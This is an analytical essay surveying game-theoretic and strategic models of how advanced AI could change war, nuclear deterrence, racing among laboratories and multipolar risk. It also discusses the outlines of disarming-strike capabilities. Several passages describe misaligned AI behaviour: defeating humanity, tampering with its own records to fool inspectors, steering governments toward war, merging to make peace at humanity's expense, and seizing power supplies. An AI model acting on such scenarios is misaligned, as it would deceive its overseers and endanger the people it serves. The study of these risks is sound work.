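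If *m* is very low, a small army is enough to deter an attack, so keeping the peace costs little. As *m* rises, each state has to spend more on deterrence, until no army it can afford is enough and war breaks out. Once *m* passes the point where attack and defense are evenly matched, war becomes less costly as *m* rises, because enlarging an army adds less to the chance of winning. When *m* is 1 and the armies start out equal, an attacker that doubles its army raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 percent. When *m* is 9, the same doubling raises it only from 90 to 95 percent, so states spend less on arms. Wars also end sooner, and the winner no longer needs an army to deter its rival. Intermediate values of *m* are worst, because states must arm heavily to keep the peace, and if peace fails they fight long wars with large armies.

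Bressler and colleagues' example of the far end of the curve is the state of Qin, which used new siege engines and a professional army to conquer the rest of China in nine years, ending more than two centuries of warfare. They also warn that leaders have often expected a quick victory and ended up in a war of attrition, as Germany did after invading the Soviet Union in 1941. There is limited evidence that the offence-defence balance affects how often wars occur, and Fearon's 1997 draft *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* notes that testing has lagged behind theory.

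The right-hand side of the U is little reassurance about AI, because the model adds up both states' payoffs, and the winner's gains can offset the loser's destruction. If the winner were a misaligned AI, the sum would include its gains, even though the people it had defeated might get nothing from the peace that followed.

The U-shape disappears if war is so destructive that even certain victory would bring greater losses than gains. Bressler and colleagues call this the "Pyrrhic victory" condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may have created it for much of the world. Under that condition, better drones or cyberweapons would not make an attack worthwhile. Whether the condition continues to hold therefore depends largely on whether nuclear retaliation remains possible as AI advances.

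### What it would take to remove a second strike

Fearon considered two routes, a strike on every warhead and a nearly perfect missile defense. A state could also disable the networks that carry its rival's launch orders. In a 2026 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that AI could help with all three but would probably not make any of them reliable.

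*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s a state with a large AI lead could build the necessary systems cheaply. The state would have to find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, destroy missile silos before they could fire, intercept whatever survived, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

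Submarines are the hardest targets. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the sea distorts it and is full of other noise. Modern submarines are also so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and directing underwater drones. Pimpale adds that radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and that lasers on satellites could find even a stationary one within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. Since both methods give only occasional sightings, underwater drones would have to follow each submarine continuously. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

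Submarines also last for decades, which makes them vulnerable to a sudden acceleration in science. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI has sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of progress, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the same acceleration could produce quieter submarines and better decoys, though a navy would still have to build them, which takes much longer than developing software.

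Mobile launchers are easier to find because they stay on land. Armies hide them under nets and bridges or in tunnels, and move them at night or under cloud. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud, and AI trained on photographs from military parades could search far more images for launchers than human analysts can. The defender can respond without advanced AI by covering roads with netting, building decoys or driving faster. Each increases the area or the number of vehicles that the attacker must hit.

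An attacker who targeted command networks would not need to find every weapon. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, but the digital links between leaders and weapons are more exposed. But according to the 80,000 Hours summary of the interview, a successful attack might only delay retaliation, and some states have systems that can retaliate automatically. A cyberattack would probably be more useful in support of a strike, delaying the response by a few minutes. Pimpale notes that submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could travel 2,000 kilometers in about ten minutes, leaving little time to launch on warning.

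### Why near-certainty is hard

Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has a 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, chance of destroying all ten. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. If the enemy's chance against each submarine rises to 99 percent, its chance of destroying all ten rises to 90 percent. If the state also has 100 mobile launchers, and the enemy has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all the launchers is only 37 percent.

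The chances of destroying each submarine might not be independent. If the attacker relies on one new sensor to find every submarine, it could have a 95 percent chance of destroying the whole fleet. In the other 5 percent of cases, the sensor might fail against all of them, and the attacker would face nearly the full retaliation. Without a rehearsal, the attacker could not find out in advance which case it was in.

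Missile defense could make up for an imperfect strike. If each interceptor hits 70 percent of the time, firing six at each of 100 surviving warheads would let through an average of 0.07 warheads. Pimpale's argument therefore doesn't require perfection at every stage. It does depend on the interceptors failing independently, however, and a decoy that fooled one might fool them all.

Cost is a further difficulty. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the price of the interceptor needed to stop it from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and an attacker that fired six interceptors at each missile would still spend six times as much as the defender spent on the missiles. A rich attacker might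 accept this if its first strike had left few missiles to intercept.

Even the tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. At two American rocket companies that Pimpale examines, research and development takes up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales about a fifth. If AI made all of this free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require the remaining costs, including materials and factory work, to fall to between a fifth and a third of their present level. But Pimpale argues that components are often expensive because of the testing and engineering behind them. An instrument that keeps a satellite correctly oriented can cost more than $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. This makes large savings plausible, but a tenfold cut probably requires cheaper manufacturing as well as cheaper research, engineering and administration.

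Leaders would also have to trust the result. Pimpale suggests that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce expected deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo on using them. Winter-Levy doubts that a president would launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because an AI system reported that it had found every target. A more realistic danger is that the other side believes such an order is possible. It might then put its weapons on higher alert or let officers launch on less evidence, raising the risk of accidental war even if nobody could ever carry out a disarming strike.

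States are already adapting to the threat. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China is building silos for 350 new launchers by the 2030s, although the paper considers silos a poor way to survive a disarming strike. It takes recent Israeli and Ukrainian strikes on strategic forces as a sign that survival is getting harder. Those strikes hit unhardened targets, so they are weak evidence about submarines.

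For Winter-Levy and Lalwani, the main question is whether AI improves faster than threatened states can respond. A country that covered the ocean with sensors or filled orbit with interceptors would give its rivals years of warning, but a sudden improvement in analyzing intelligence it already collected might give them none. This second kind of advance is cheap and hard to see, and it probably poses the greatest risk to deterrence. But it would help most with finding weapons, and the attacker would still need the missiles and interceptors to act on what it found.

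### The balance at technological maturity

*Technological maturity* is the state in which nearly every physically possible technology has been developed. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, technology can change the offense-defense balance by creating new forms of conflict, by changing how well existing weapons work, or by increasing the amount that each side can invest. At maturity there would be almost nothing left to invent, so of these three, only the amount of investment could still change much. A power might still worry that a rival had a hidden stockpile, but it would not have to worry about a secret breakthrough.

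The arguments that attack will win are mostly about the period before the technology matures. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only give a state with inferior AI time to build a more resilient deterrent, and that it will be too slow to do so. The cost advantage Pimpale describes also goes to the side with better AI, and it would disappear if both sides had equally good AI and factories. A stronger power could disarm a weaker one before then, so these arguments bear more on how many powers reach maturity than on whether the survivors could defeat each other.

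The case for defense depends on complete coverage. Two mature powers could search their software until almost no flaws remained, or prove mathematically that critical programs behave as intended. They could also replace the neglected systems that Murphy and Stone worry about. This argument is convincing for software, where a patch costs almost nothing to copy, but less so for cities, which a defender has to protect with physical equipment at every point. It fails for missile defense if interceptors cannot form a complete barrier.

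Others doubt that there is a single balance to forecast. Garfinkel and Dafoe write of "an" offense-defense balance, which depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the powers involved. Bressler and colleagues point out that, with the same weapons, France could attack Germany more easily than Britain because Britain lay across the English Channel. Distances between stars could also make attack harder. A missile shield, though defensive, could make a nuclear first strike more attractive.

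This last view fits the models best, since their results differ for software, tanks and missiles. It also allows for an outcome that a single balance would hide, in which a mature power is almost impossible to conquer, with secure computers and a swarm over every factory, but easy to devastate with missiles or pathogens. Its rivals could gain little by attacking it, but they could threaten it with enormous losses, much as nuclear powers threaten each other now.

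## Models of risk as the number of AI actors grows

If AI powers could devastate each other more easily than they could conquer each other, everyone's safety would depend partly on how many of them there were. The simplest model treats each one as a separate source of danger. If each of *n* actors has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given period, the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

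1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2 percent per decade, the total over one decade is 4 percent for two actors and 18 percent for ten. Adding decades raises the total in the same way as adding actors, so for ten actors it reaches 64 percent over fifty years.

Real actors would not be fully independent. If half of each actor's risk came from a flaw in a design that all ten shared, the total risk would fall from 18 to about 10 percent, because the shared flaw counts only once. But that flaw would affect all ten at once, so no actor would be left unharmed to help the others.

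Actors might also police each other. If each actor had a 30 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe started by another, the total risk would rise from 2 percent with one actor to about 3 percent with two or three, then fall to 0.8 percent with ten. If the chance were only 10 percent, the total risk with ten actors would still be 7.5 percent. The calculation assumes that no actor leaves the policing to others.

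Finally, *p* may itself depend on *n*, because actors take more or less care depending on what their rivals do.

### Cutting safety to win a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

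A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The *enmity e* is 0 if the team does not mind losing and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 5, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is five times the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

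The model looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

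*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety the most. If capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, and extra teams tend to shrink that lead. The formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give these risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

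| What each team knows | μ | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 5 | 3% | 1% | 17% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 10% | 22% | 38% |

Adding teams never makes the race safer when teams know nobody's capability or everybody's. But when each team knows only its own capability and μ is 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this case, and that a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players similarly took risks after falling behind.

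The reversal occurs only under limited conditions. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8. Even when μ is 5, the benefit disappears as more teams join, because with ten teams the competition is fierce enough that fairly strong teams cut safety too. A regulator that split up a large laboratory to gain this benefit would need to know μ, which nobody has measured.

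The model assumes that the best score always wins and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Both assumptions fit a multipolar world badly. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax them for a race between two states. They add luck, so that a state with a lower score sometimes wins, and find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close. They also find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's technology contributes more to the risk. In a world with several AI powers, the losers would presumably still deploy their systems, so the original model probably understates the danger.

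Enmity is easier to change than the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by the winner to donate part of its profits. If every team valued the donations as much as its own winnings, a pledge of half the prize would cut enmity from 1 to 0.5. With five teams, public capabilities and μ equal to 1, this would reduce the risk from 83 to 67 percent. As with Tan's shared prize, the winner might be strong enough to break the promise once it has won.

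### Models of competing laboratories from 2026

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. A faster laboratory has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but adds to the risk of a loss of control that would ruin every laboratory. In the model, two laboratories each devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe during takeoff is 53 percent. With three laboratories, each devotes 50 percent and the probability is 75 percent. With four or five, each devotes 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81 percent. If three laboratories instead followed the pace that was best for them jointly, takeoff would last 69 months rather than 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

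These levels are not forecasts, because the 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and Gan set the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would choose to spend 50 percent. The model itself supplies the direction of change. It divides a fixed hazard among the laboratories, so a new one adds no danger unless a laboratory speeds up. The risk still rises because laboratories speed up when each bears a smaller share of the hazard its research creates and has more rivals from which to take the prize.

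When Gan instead gives every laboratory a fixed hazard of its own, as in the simple formula, the reward for speed is greatest with three laboratories. Beyond that, laboratories may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises with each laboratory added, from one to five. The number of laboratories matters much less if they all publish their findings immediately, because none can then get ahead and all slow to the pace that is best for the group. But real laboratories publish late or not at all, and published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

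In Gan's model, each laboratory brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms dividing a fixed pool of resources. As the number of firms in the model grows, the industry spends more of the pool on speed and less on safety, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number, all the firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's two players race against their own interests for the same reason, but in this model firms do so only when there are enough of them.

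The same model contains an exception to the rule that more entrants mean more risk. A government project that put safety first could make the other competitors more cautious. A new entrant's effect on risk therefore depends on how it behaves as well as on how many rivals it has.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show when two firms can sustain restraint without a regulator. They don't model what happens with more firms. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger grows as the leading firm moves further ahead of safety research. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. If the hazard from racing is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or keep pace with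 safety, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, constant racing is unstable, because a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races.

Secrecy weakens this restraint, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In an earlier model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is irreversible, and two rational firms always stop by a certain point if each sees immediately when the other has stopped. That argument extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops knows the rest will see it. But it becomes fragile when firms doubt each other, and adding firms then makes a halt harder to trust even if the incentives don't change. If every rival has an independent 90 percent chance of honoring a halt, a firm with one rival can be 90 percent confident that the halt will hold, but a firm with nine can be only 39 percent confident.

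### Accidents and wars

None of these races includes a war. Their disasters happen because somebody builds an unsafe AI, which could happen even if the actors never threaten each other. A war needs at least two sides, so the opportunities for war grow with the number of pairs. Two powers form one pair, while ten form 45. If each pair had an independent 2 percent chance of war in a decade, the chance of at least one war would be 2 percent with two powers and about 60 percent with ten. Most pairs would have little to fight over, and alliances would connect their decisions, so 60 percent illustrates the high end. Still, for ten powers to have the same overall risk of war as two, the risk per pair would have to be about a forty-fifth as high.

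The accident models support having fewer actors, but some ways of reducing their number can raise the risk of war. A merger between two companies lowers the risk of an accident without giving anyone a reason to fight. A state that tries to reduce the number of racers by getting far ahead of its rivals may provoke them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticizes Aschenbrenner on this point, because he seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war. It adds that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

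### Ten AIs, one of them good

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several superintelligent AIs would probably be safer for humanity than one. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10 percent chance of having good values. If a single AI takes over, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good ruler. If there are many, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

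If ten independent AIs each have a 10 percent chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. At least one is almost certain to be bad, since the chance that all ten are good is one in ten billion. Ten AIs are much safer than one if a single good AI can protect humanity from all the bad ones, but they are almost certainly fatal if a single bad AI can destroy humanity whatever the others do.

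Between these extremes, the answer depends on how many good AIs it takes to restrain the bad ones. The chance of having at least two good AIs among ten is 26 percent, which is higher than the 10 percent chance that a single AI is good, but the chance of having at least three is only 7 percent. Ten AIs are the safer choice only if one or two good ones are enough to hold off eight or nine bad ones. These figures also assume that each AI turns out good or bad independently. If all ten came from the same flawed training method, they might all be good or all be bad, and the chance of having a good one would fall toward 10 percent.

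Whether so few defenders could succeed depends on the kind of attack, since a contagious pathogen is much harder to stop than a cyberattack. A good AI might have to strike first, and the resulting war could kill the people the AI meant to protect. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that persistent conflict could reverse their conclusion.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly prefers several AIs to one, but without assuming that any of them is good. If people can flee from one greedy superintelligence to another, each superintelligence has a reason to treat them well enough to keep them. People would fare worse under a monopoly, although even a monopolist would want them to stay productive. The argument only works if people can leave and have something the AIs want. A war could close the borders, and a fully automated economy might have little use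 for human work.

### Nuclear spread and the unilateralist's curse

The best-known case for more armed powers concerns nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that their gradual spread could make the world more stable. Leaders often start conventional wars because they misjudge the outcome, but they are unlikely to misjudge what a nuclear reply would do to their cities. Even a small arsenal deters if part of it would survive an attack, so a new nuclear state does not need to match its enemies' arsenals.

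Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent, replied that organizations, not perfectly rational leaders, handle the weapons. Armed forces follow routines, hide mistakes and sometimes favor preventive war, so more nuclear states mean more chances of an accident or an unauthorized launch. Both arguments can be right, because the spread of nuclear weapons could make each pair of states less likely to fight deliberately while increasing the number of places where an accident or unauthorized launch could happen.

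Waltz's reasoning applies to AI powers only if they can retaliate reliably, know whom to retaliate against, and fear losing what retaliation would destroy. An AI with copies in many countries might not have that fear. The victim of a missile attack usually knows where the missile came from, but if one of ten powers were hit by a cyberattack or an engineered disease, it might have nine suspects, and the more suspects there are, the less each has to fear. Waltz also assumed that nuclear weapons would spread slowly, which would give states time to build forces that could survive an attack. Ten powers that reached superintelligence within a year would not have that time.

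The risk can grow with the number of actors even when all of them mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call one reason for this the *unilateralist's curse* (2016). When any member of a group can take an action alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Suppose the true value of releasing a new AI is −1, meaning it would do more harm than good, and each power estimates that value with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A single power has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the release would be beneficial. The chance that at least one power makes this mistake is 58 percent with five powers and 82 percent with ten.

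The unilateralist's curse also affects AIs that police other AIs. A good AI that is willing to attack a dangerous rival may attack a harmless one by mistake, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of AIs doing the policing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each actor give weight to the fact that the others have held back. If six of the ten powers had to agree before anyone acted, the chance of a mistaken release in the example would fall from 82 percent to about 0.2 percent. The same rule would make it slower and harder to stop a real threat, which matters most when attacks take only days to prepare.

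### When three powers can form alliances

A third power also changes the bargaining that normally keeps two powers from fighting, because any two of the three can join forces against the other.

Suppose three equally strong powers each hold a third of a prize worth 1, and any two are certain to defeat the third in a war that destroys 0.2 of the prize. Two allies together hold 0.67 and would have 0.80 after winning. The third power could offer one of them more to change sides, but the abandoned ally could then make a better offer. No division removes every pair's incentive to attack unless war would destroy at least a third of the prize. The three might still keep the peace, but they would need alliances they could trust or a shared expectation that potential attackers would fail to cooperate.

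Fear of being the next target can partly restrain two allies from eliminating a third power. Once the third is gone, each ally faces the other without a possible partner, so the weaker one might protect the victim. This works only if the protector notices the attack in time and the victim survives long enough to receive help. An AI attack that disabled one power before the others could respond would rule out such help and leave the survivors to bargain over what remained.

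## Arguments that advanced AI would make war less likely

Advanced AI could also help rivals find settlements and keep them. Some reasons to expect this require the AI to be *aligned*, meaning that its goals match what its makers intended, while others apply to any AI that pursues its goals rationally, including a misaligned one.

### Agreeing on who would win

Rivals may fight because both expect to win, and better forecasts could bring their expectations closer together. They don't have to agree exactly to avoid war. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each side values war at 0.8 times its chance of winning. A settlement can then satisfy both if their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 125 percent (1/0.8). In the earlier example of private information, each side thought it had an 80 percent chance, for a total of 160 percent. If a forecast that both trust lowered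 each estimate to 60 percent, the total would be 120 percent and a settlement would be possible.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states must guess at each other's strength and limits. AGI could reduce the guesswork by simulating a crisis, including the economic damage from sanctions or the chance that a proxy force would escalate the fighting. Rivals could each run their own simulations, using agreed tests and formats, and compare the results without sharing one system. Kreps therefore prefers fast progress that others can observe to slow progress in secret.

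But AI also makes the outcome of a war harder to forecast. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) considers a war between AI systems and people, but much of its reasoning applies to any AI powers. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and the weapons would be new. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that states can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its networks.

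Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even superintelligence could predict whether a war will break out or turn nuclear, because the outcome depends on too many interactions. Leaders also have no real tests to check such forecasts against, so they might not be able to tell a good forecast from a misleading one. This objection is weaker for forecasts of a single battle, since armies can test weapons and hold exercises.

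Uncertainty can also discourage war. Fearon notes that a state has less confidence in any complex operation if it suspects intruders in its own systems, and calls this a possible "mild force for peace". If the suspicion lowers both sides' estimates to 60 percent, it has the same effect as a trusted forecast. War could become more likely, however, if only one side had AI that could clear its own networks and disable its enemy's command systems.

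Even a perfect forecast would not stop a declining power from wanting to fight while it still could. Powell also finds that a lack of information is often a poor explanation for long wars, since years of fighting should teach both sides who is stronger.

### Advisers and mediators

AI could restrain leaders by warning them about consequences they had overlooked, or by proposing compromises that neither side had considered. It might also be less prone to the emotions that distort human decisions. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, describes a mediator called Medi that helps two people, Alice and Bob, cooperate in a video game. Alice can pay an in-game cost to write her own message to Bob, or send one of Medi's suggestions for free. Bob can walk away if he doesn't like the plans, so Medi has to find ones that appeal to both players. According to *TASRA*, any given attempt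 to resolve global conflicts with AI is unlikely to succeed, but the possible benefit is large enough to justify trying.

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that major wars usually stem in large part from bad decisions by clever leaders who had reasonably good information. He doubts that AI will solve this. A leader who wants a war can ignore an adviser or find one that agrees. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that current systems readily pander to human biases, and mentions that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

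An AI adviser can be honest and still be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the strategist Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Sarah Kreps accepts that even a rare false output could cause escalation if officials trusted it and based further decisions on it.

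This argument depends on alignment more than the other arguments for peace do, because a misaligned AI adviser could steer a government toward war for its own purposes. It also works best if both governments have good advisers, since a rival could exploit a leader who was the only one listening to good advice.

### Checking compliance with treaties

States would find it easier to limit AI weapons if they could detect cheating. Brundage proposes tracking computing power. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, and few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could locate the chips and ask the owners to account for their use. The aim would be to reduce unexplained capacity, or "dark compute", to an acceptable level. AI could help inspectors, for example by comparing satellite images, electricity records and computer logs.

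Suppose a country has 1 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 950,000 of them. If 100,000 chips can train a forbidden model in three months, the 50,000 unaccounted for could do it in six, which gives the inspectors some time to notice. If better algorithms then halve the computing needed, those 50,000 chips could finish in three months. The acceptable number of unaccounted-for chips would therefore have to shrink as algorithms improved.

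The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same system can manage a supply chain or coordinate a swarm of drones, so inspectors have to look closely to tell which it is doing. But close inspection can reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware, so inspectors can recognize it more easily.

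An AI inspector might also reduce the secrecy problem, because it could examine everything in a data center, report only whether the owner had broken the treaty, and then be erased. The inspector would have to be trustworthy, even if the powers under inspection were not aligned. In the scenario by the AI Futures Project, two AIs test each other for misalignment, and human scientists find the results ambiguous because the misaligned AI has tampered with its own records.

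### AI systems that bind themselves

Unlike a government, an AI might be able to build a promise into its own program. In the earlier example of a shift in power, B had reason to attack before A's new AI was ready, because A could not guarantee B good terms afterward. If A were an AI and could prove that it would always leave B 35 percent of the prize, B would do better to accept than to fight for an expected 32 percent.

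*A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists several ways to make such promises. One AI could check another's commitment with interpretability tools, which examine how a model works internally. Two AIs could jointly train a successor and agree on what it should value. An AI could also adopt a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that draws threats away from what it originally cared about. In the AI Futures Project scenario, two misaligned AIs merge so that neither can betray the other. None of these methods requires an AI to share human values, so misaligned AIs could use them to make peace at humanity's expense.

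B would have to know that the program A had shown it was the one running on A's machines, and that A had no hidden copies running a different program, before it could trust A's promise. Checking this would require the same access that makes arms inspections difficult. B would also have to understand what the program would do in new situations, which is hard with today's neural networks because their behavior comes from billions of learned numbers instead of readable rules.

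The ability to make binding commitments could also cause wars, because it makes threats as believable as promises. Suppose A and B each commit irrevocably to fight unless they get 60 percent of the prize, before either learns of the other's commitment. No division can give both 60 percent, so they must fight even though neither wanted a war.

If fighting starts, the two sides may find it hard to agree on limits. Goldstein notes that enemies often limit wars by observing the same restraints, such as sparing each other's cities or keeping the fighting within certain borders. An AI without civilians, cities or territory has nothing comparable for its enemy to spare. Goldstein suggests that giving AI systems physical territory might make such limits easier to agree on.

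### Growth instead of conquest

If AI makes economies grow very quickly, a power may gain more by building than by conquering. Suppose two equal powers each produce 1 unit a year, and output doubles every year. If one could seize the other instantly and without damage, it would produce 2 units a year, the same output it would reach by waiting a year. Conquest is therefore worth one year's growth. If the war stops the winner's growth for a year, the winner ends up with what peace would have given it, and any damage or risk of defeat makes war the worse choice.

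Conquering a rival of equal size would double a power's output. At an ordinary growth rate of 3 percent a year, that is worth about 23 years of growth, so a one-year war could look worthwhile. If output doubles every year, the same conquest is worth only one year of growth, and seizing a rival a tenth as large is worth only about 50 days.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Eric Drexler, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the related idea that abundance could largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict. Neither idea requires aligned AI, because even a selfish AI has no reason to fight for what it can build sooner. But whether building is faster depends on how long a war lasts compared with how long output takes to double. If output doubles in a year, a one-month war that did no damage would put the winner 11 months ahead. If AI speeds up war as much as it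 speeds up growth, conquest may be as attractive as before.

The calculation also fails if the final prize is a fixed stock, such as all the matter and energy a civilization could ever reach. Faster growth lets the powers use the stock sooner but doesn't enlarge it. If two powers would otherwise split it equally, conquest doubles the winner's share, however fast their economies grow. A year's delay hardly matters if the stock lasts for billions of years.

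A fixed stock still doesn't make war better than a good settlement, but it leaves less room for misjudgment. If war would destroy a fifth of the stock, agreement is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125 percent. If war would destroy only 1 percent, the limit is 101 percent. The temptation to fight also depends on what each power wants. A government that could meet all its citizens' needs with a thousandth of the stock has little reason to risk its half for the whole, but an AI that values every additional unit equally would take the gamble if it offered a higher expected share.

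Fearon gives another reason why growth might not lead to conquest. He compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Nuclear weapons make the contest more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more can outbid a richer one, so a huge economic lead gives a state little power to invade. A state that believed this would have less reason to attack a faster-growing rival before the rival became too strong.

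### Trade and legal rights

Trade can give AI systems a reason to keep their partners alive. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Their model starts with humans and a misaligned AI, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack.

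A contract not to fight would not help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But small contracts are enforceable, such as one in which people give an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. In the model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking. Fighting is still the best response for a side that expects an attack, so each must also believe that the other intends to keep trading.

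The result depends on trade lasting. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value people place on later gains, and write that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if there is a 0.1 percent chance after each deal that trade will end, the two sides will make only 1,000 deals on average, worth 3,000, so attacking is worth more. Trade prevents war in this model only if the chance of its ending is below 0.06 percent per deal.

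Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But all these people had something to offer one another, which might not be true of humans and a superintelligence.

Humans might still have something to sell even if AI were better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would still save $200 by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because human workers don't use up chips. An AI that was short of energy would not have this reason to hire people, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong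 incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve, and that trade would not restrain an AI powerful enough to attack while losing almost nothing.

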